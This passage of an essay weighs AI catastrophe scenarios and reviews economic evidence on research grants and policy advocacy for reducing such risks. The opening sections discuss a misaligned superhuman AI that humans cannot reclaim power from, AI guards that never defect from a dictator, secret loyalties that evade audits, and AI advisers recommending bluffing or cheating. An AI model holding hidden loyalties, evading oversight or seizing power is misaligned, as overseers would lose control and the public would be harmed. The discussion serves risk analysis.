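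To verify an agreement, two rival states could build an AI inspector that examines secret records and reports only whether anyone has broken it, much like a warhead test that reveals nothing about the design. Each state would need proof that the inspector was not secretly loyal to the other, which is harder to get than assurance that its own systems obey it.

Every government would have excellent advice in negotiations. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that represent ordinary people's interests, along with better tools for forecasting and bargaining. One of Herd's readers expects obedient systems to warn their operators when an order would lead to disaster. Good advice should prevent wars that start from miscalculation. It would do less where interests really conflict, since a system that serves only its operator may advise bluffing or cheating.

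The most persuasive reply is that misaligned superhuman AI is the hardest of these dangers to reverse. Dictators die, and survivors can rebuild after most wars, but people could not expect to take power back from a hostile system more capable than themselves. Steve Byrnes, a colleague of Nielsen's, adds that if a single superintelligent system is going to dominate the world, what matters is making it aligned. However, a dictatorship that uses loyal AI would be harder to reverse than an ordinary one, because its AI guards would never change sides and could keep enforcing the founder's wishes after his death. Kulveit and colleagues also regard the gradual loss of human influence as effectively irreversible.

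### What scenarios can establish, and signs to watch

A scenario can show that an outcome is possible and which steps it depends on, but it gives little idea of how likely the outcome is. An argument with many steps is much less likely to be right than any one of them, because every step must hold. Adding vivid detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less probable. However, the four dangers are separate routes to catastrophe, so if each had an independent 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 19 percent.

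Nielsen compares the debate about superintelligence with climate science in the early twentieth century, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about whether carbon dioxide from human activity could warm the planet because they relied on different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and Nielsen thinks arguments about superintelligence are still at the earlier stage. Climate scientists at least had measurements with which to improve their models. Some events would provide equivalent evidence about superintelligence.

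| Scenario | Signs that would raise confidence in it | Signs that would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Untrained people complete dangerous laboratory work with AI help; safeguards stay cheap to remove | Nearly all DNA suppliers screen orders; modified models turn out to be little use in a real laboratory |
| Seizure of power | An audit finds a secret loyalty; an army depends on one company's AI; one executive can change a leading model without anyone else's approval | Several independent bodies use the same models and can inspect how the developer trained them |
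| Gradual loss of influence | Labour's share of income falls steadily; AI systems control more spending without supervision; governments that live on AI taxes restrict political rights | Voters keep their influence in the countries that automate most |
| War between states | Governments hide AI programmes or discuss striking before a rival catches up; attacks regularly beat defences | States accept inspections and use a working channel for reporting incidents |

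Kulveit and colleagues propose several of the economic measures and would also track how complex laws become, to gauge whether people can still understand them. Labour's share of American income has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, so a lasting fall would stand out, though globalisation or weaker unions could also cause one. Signs of a planned seizure of power are much harder to interpret. A clean audit might mean that the model has no secret loyalty or that someone has hidden it well, so limits on who can change the model are better evidence than the audit's result.

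## Studies of research grants and policy advocacy

To decide where to give another dollar, a donor needs to estimate its *counterfactual impact*, the difference it would make compared with what would have happened without it. Knowing which danger is growing is not enough. Economists have sometimes measured the counterfactual impact of research grants almost as well as a randomised trial would. They usually cannot do this for advocacy, so anyone choosing between the two has to compare fairly good evidence with guesswork.

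### Firms just above and just below the line

Firms that win research grants usually do better than firms that don't, but officials try to pick the best firms, so this comparison overstates the grants' effect. Sabrina Howell, an economist at New York University, addressed this problem in a study of the US Department of Energy's grants to small businesses. She compared firms ranked just above and just below the funding cutoff, a method called a *regression discontinuity design*. Officials rank the applicants in each competition, about 11 on average, without knowing how many will be funded. A separate office decides that number, usually one or two. Firms on either side of the cutoff should therefore be similar, and a later gap between them shows the effect of the grant.

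Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, found that the first grant a firm can win, about $150,000, raised its chance of later attracting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent and its chance of earning revenue from 52 to 63 percent. The officials' rankings did not predict which firms would succeed, so investors had little reason to treat a grant as a sign of quality. Howell thinks the grants worked because they paid for prototypes, which showed investors that the technology did what the firm claimed.

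The effect on patents is positive, but its size is unclear. Howell's *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019) reported that the first grant raised a firm's patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, by about 250 percent. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, summarised the published paper, Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017), as showing an increase of at least 30 percent.

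Winners can apply for a second grant of up to $1 million, but the second grant had no significant effect on employment, payroll, revenue or wages. It did seem to double a firm's weighted patents, but there were so few applicants that Howell could only compare winners with losers, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. The $1 million would have paid for six or seven first grants. The programme's rules may partly explain the weak results, because they barred a firm from changing its business strategy or letting investors own more than half of it. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reports that almost 40 percent of first-round winners never applied for the second grant, and that firms with venture capital were especially unlikely to apply.

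### Lucky research areas at the NIH

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund more research than any other body in the world. Committees of scientists score the applications, and each institute funds the best-ranked ones until its budget runs out. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, looked at the 25 applications on either side of each institute's cut-off, where a small difference in rank decides which are funded.

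Suppose ten of these borderline applications concern cell signalling in cancer, and seven win instead of the expected five. An average grant is $1.6 million, so the field has received $3.2 million more than expected, for reasons that have little to do with its promise. Azoulay and colleagues used such windfalls to estimate the effect of extra public money on patenting by private companies.

An extra $10 million in public funding produced 2.7 more company patents, or one for every $3.7 million. The figure would have been zero if public money had only replaced private research, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 5.4. A second method, which used both ordinary and lucky changes in funding, gave a more precise estimate of 3.6, but it is less able to rule out that money followed promising science.

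Half the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted, so a study limited to that disease would have missed half the benefit.

### Who gets the spillovers

Benefits to people other than a grant's recipient are called spillovers. Howell's 2014 paper found little sign of them in energy, but Myers and Lanahan's *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (2022) found that for each patent by a grant recipient, spillovers led other inventors to produce three more, many of them in fields far from the one the government had chosen. Myers and Lanahan used the fact that some American states automatically add money to federal small-business grants, which gives some technologies more funding for reasons unrelated to their quality. The results probably differ because Howell looked at citations, whereas Myers and Lanahan also counted patents that never cited the recipient's work.

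Their earlier results, in the National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, are more relevant to reducing a particular risk. One extra patent cost the government about $0.3 million if the count included loosely related patents, but about $2.3 million if it included only patents close to the grant's stated aim. Firms in other states also tended to do less work on the targeted technology, presumably because a subsidised rival had got ahead of them.

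Inventions of any kind can serve a finance ministry that wants economic growth, but a foundation that wants a vaccine against all coronaviruses, or a warhead detector that reveals no secrets, has to use the higher price because unrelated inventions don't serve its goal. In AI, a spillover can even do harm if Nielsen is right that a training method developed partly for safety helped start the commercial race.

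### Why the results don't carry over to problems with no known approach

All these studies measure the effect of one more grant in a field that already has plenty of applicants. The NIH windfalls went to projects that scientists had already proposed. As Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge, the method leaves out scientists who might enter a field because they expect funding. A donor considering research on aligning superhuman AI would mostly want to know whether funding would draw more scientists into the field.

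Averages are also a poor guide when success is rare. If one research programme in a hundred finds a method that works, a study of 50 programmes has about a 60 percent chance of including no successes (0.99⁵⁰). An economist would then reasonably conclude that the money achieved nothing, but would conclude that the field was very good value if the sample happened to include a success.

Patents are a doubtful measure of progress, because cuts to public research funding can increase their number. Howell and several colleagues followed researchers at 22 American universities whose federal funding had fallen. They became twice as likely to file a patent but published less, especially in basic science. Companies had partly replaced the government as funders, and companies want to own the results.

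Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025) argue in *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs* that the small-business programme is best suited to small, well-defined but risky technologies with large public benefits, and that researchers should study what gets invented as well as who invents it. Better seismic sensors or cheaper far-ultraviolet lamps would fit that description, but a theory of how to supervise an AI system more capable than its supervisors would not, because nobody can yet write a specification for one.

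One result bears loosely on such problems. The US Air Force ran two kinds of competition at the same time, one on narrow topics it had chosen and one that let firms propose whatever they thought it needed. Winning an open competition made the military more likely to adopt a firm's technology and investors more likely to fund the firm, while winning a narrow one had no measurable effect on either. Funders that don't know the solution to a problem may therefore do better to let applicants propose their own, but this may not hold where applicants, unlike the Air Force's, have no ideas to propose.

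Famous successes do not show how well public research funding works overall. The economist Arnaud Dyevre mentions lithium-ion batteries, which the Department of Energy helped to pioneer in the 1970s, and notes that many people regard such examples as cherry-picked. Battery chemistries that failed get less attention. The same selection problem applies to the $337 million in early US funding for mRNA vaccines, which looks like an excellent investment now that the vaccines have worked.

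### What money buys in politics

The broadest study of advocacy, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009), found that the better-funded side was only slightly more likely to get its way. This was partly because rich and poor groups often worked on the same side, and partly because existing policy already reflected earlier victories by the powerful. For up to four years, the study followed 98 issues chosen at random from those Washington lobbyists were working on. Policy did not change on most of them, but when it did, it tended to change a lot.

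Studies of individual companies seem to show the opposite. In *Lobbying and Taxes*, Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons (2009) estimated that each extra dollar a firm spent on lobbying lowered its taxes by $6 to $20. This may overstate the effect of lobbying, since firms lobby hardest when they expect to win.

Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) examines energy legislation in the Congress of 2007 and 2008 and finds that lobbying had only a very small effect on whether a policy passed. The average return on lobbying was still over 130 percent, because the policies were worth so much to the firms. A tax clause has few opponents, but a limit on emissions or on AI training has well-organised ones, and its benefits are spread across people who mostly don't know the bill exists.

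Persuading the public is hard too. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, pooled 49 field experiments, and its best estimate of the effect of calls, letters and visits on how people voted was zero. Kalla and Broockman have found one method that changes attitudes. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), canvassers in Miami spent about ten minutes getting voters to talk about their own experience of being judged, and the change in attitudes lasted at least three months. In later trials of similar conversations, about immigrants as well as transgender people, the effect was about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to the 53rd percentile of opinion. Nobody has shown that a shift of that size changes laws on nuclear weapons or AI, which few voters think about when they vote.

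Access to officials may be easier to buy. In another experiment, Kalla and Broockman (2016) had an advocacy group ask 191 congressional offices for a meeting. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the group revealed that the attendees were donors.

### Judging the advocate instead of the campaign

*The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Teles and Schmitt, 2011) explains why trials of advocacy are rare and why the usual evaluation tools fail. Unlike a vaccine, a political tactic stops working once opponents adapt to it, so last year's success is a weak guide to next year's. Progress also comes in jumps, and a group may look useless for ten years and then have an enormous effect in one month. A campaign that stops a bad law produces no visible change to measure.

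They recommend that funders judge advocates by their networks, reputation and ability to change course, and spread money across several of them as an investor would. This is sensible, but judging advocates is also difficult, since one can have a good reputation among funders without having influence over legislators.

### A five-million-dollar campaign

Suppose a campaign costs $5 million and has a 5 percent chance of getting a government to spend an additional $1 billion on reducing a risk. The expected gain is $50 million, ten times the cost. If the chance is 0.5 percent, the expected gain is $5 million, and the donor might as well have paid for the work directly. The last column of the table adds a 0.5 percent chance of backlash, in which the field loses $1 billion it would otherwise have received.

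| Chance that the campaign succeeds | Expected public money | Return per dollar | Return per dollar with backlash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 million | 10 | 9 |
| 1% | $10 million | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5% | $5 million | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1% | $1 million | 0.2 | −0.8 |

The decision depends entirely on the chance of success in the first column, which is hard to estimate from experience. If a donor thinks 5 percent and 0.5 percent are equally likely to be the true figure, and the campaign fails, the donor should lower the probability of the higher figure only from 50 percent to 49 percent, because failure was likely either way. Ruling out 5 percent with the usual 95 percent confidence would take about 60 failures in a row (0.95⁶⁰ is just under 5 percent), at a cost of $300 million, and the 60 campaigns would have to be alike.

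Even when a bill passes after an advocacy campaign, the campaign's effect is hard to judge because the government might have acted anyway. If such bills pass 40 percent of the time without a campaign and 45 percent with one, an evaluator would need about 1,500 bills in each group to detect the difference reliably.

When the stakes are large, almost any campaign can look worthwhile. *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) estimated that lobbying lowered the chance of enacting the American climate bill of 2009 by 13 percentage points, at an expected cost of $60 billion in climate damage. This implies that the bill was worth about $460 billion, so a $5 million campaign would have paid for itself by raising the bill's chances by about a thousandth of a percentage point. No one can distinguish an effect that small from no effect or slight harm.

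### Nuclear weapons: a quick success and a slow field

Philanthropists' best example of a research grant influencing policy is the Nunn-Lugar programme, which paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, had supported a Harvard team under the physicist Ashton Carter that studied what would happen to the arsenal if the Soviet Union broke up. In November 1991 a first attempt to fund such work failed in Congress. Carter and others briefed senators on the study, and within weeks the Senate approved a smaller version by 86 votes to 8. If the study raised the chance of approval by only one percentage point, it added $4 million in expectation to the first year's funding, which was $400 million. The effect may have been much larger, or it may have been close to zero, because a failed coup in Moscow that August had already alarmed many senators.

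The MacArthur Foundation was providing close to half of the world's private funding for nuclear policy when it announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. An outside evaluation had concluded that the foundation was unlikely to reach its main goal, which concerned the material used to make nuclear bombs. Leaving was reasonable by that measure, but Teles and Schmitt would probably have asked whether the grants were keeping experts available for when governments needed them. Carter's team could brief the Senate in 1991 because someone had paid for expertise before there was any demand for it. A foundation that leaves while governments are uninterested will not have people ready when a government changes its mind.

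Whether the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons has succeeded depends on how success is defined. It persuaded hundreds of organisations to make one demand, won a treaty banning the weapons in 2017 and received the Nobel Peace Prize that year, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty.

### Climate and pandemics: money that met resistance

The 2009 climate bill failed in the Senate after years of expensive preparation. Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, examined the failure in *Naming the Problem* (2013). Large environmental groups had negotiated the bill with big companies, expecting corporate support to bring Republican votes. Skocpol argues that Republican voters and activists had turned against climate policy from about 2007, so corporate support no longer brought those votes, and that the groups had no network outside Washington to press wavering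 senators. Supporters of health reform, which became law in 2010, had paid for such a network in the states.

The comparison is instructive, but it covers only one pair of cases. Others blame the failure on the recession or on President Obama's decision to put health first. If they are right, a grassroots campaign would have cost more and still failed.

Evaluators have nonetheless tried to estimate the cost-effectiveness of climate advocacy. In 2018 Founders Pledge, which advises donors, estimated that the best groups could avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide for about a dollar or less. The estimate depends on judgments about how much credit each group deserves for past laws. Even if a group deserved only a fiftieth of the credit it was given, it would avoid a tonne for about $50 or less, which is still cheaper than removing carbon from the air at $100 a tonne. But the researchers chose groups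 that had campaigned for laws that passed, and some of those laws might have passed without them.

The clearest lesson about backlash in pandemic policy came from a 2022 congressional primary in Oregon. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, funded a political committee that spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, who campaigned on preventing pandemics. Flynn's rivals made the outside money an issue, and he lost by a wide margin. Congress funded little of the $65 billion preparedness plan that the Biden administration had proposed in 2021. Nobody can say whether the campaign spending made pandemic prevention less popular in Congress, but the imprisonment of the cause's largest donor cannot have helped.

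Backlash seems to come mainly from organised opponents. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Guess and Coppock ran three large survey experiments and found no sign that evidence against people's views made them hold those views more strongly.

### AI: how many researchers for each advocate

In 2025 the head of a small Washington advocacy group counted about 202 full-time researchers and 56 advocates working on AI governance in the United States, a ratio of 3.6 to one. He left out his own staff of ten, whom major donors had declined to fund, and technical alignment research. He calculated that the ratio would still be close to three to one if researchers spent a tenth of their time on advocacy. He thinks it should be reversed, because researchers only help by making advocates more effective.

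Whether he is right depends on how research and advocacy combine, which nobody has measured. If the result is the square root of researchers times advocates, so that both matter equally, moving 73 people from research to advocacy would make the numbers equal and raise the result by about 21 percent. If research mattered three times as much, the best ratio would be three researchers to one advocate, and the field would already be close to that. His argument also assumes that a second advocate achieves as much as the first, which is hard to reconcile with Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that resources have a weak effect.

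Opponents of regulation have much more to spend. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbyists, estimated that the technology industry spends €151 million a year lobbying the European Union. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Research funding is on a similar scale. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest private funder of AI safety, offered about $40 million for technical work in one call for proposals in 2025. Britain's Alignment Project had £27 million by early 2026.

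Safety advocates are unlikely to win by outspending these companies. The Oregon primary suggests that trying could also make their cause look like a rich man's project. A bill also becomes harder to pass once one party sees it as the other's. Advocates reply that AI policy is already partisan and that waiting also does harm. They point to successes such as the one in the Canadian Parliament, where one employee of the campaign group ControlAI assembled a cross-party group of members and prompted hearings on superintelligence. This case is encouraging, but people cite it because it worked, and nobody has published a list of the parliaments where the same approach failed.

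A randomized trial could test some effects of policy advocacy. By mid-2026, about 40 of the 535 members of the US Congress, or 7 percent, had publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of control over it. Advocates could brief a randomly chosen half of the offices first, then compare what the two groups of members said and sponsored over the following year. If briefings doubled the share who spoke up, the trial would probably detect it, but a rise from 7 to 8 percent would be too small to distinguish from chance. In either case, the trial would not show whether the briefings caused a law to pass.
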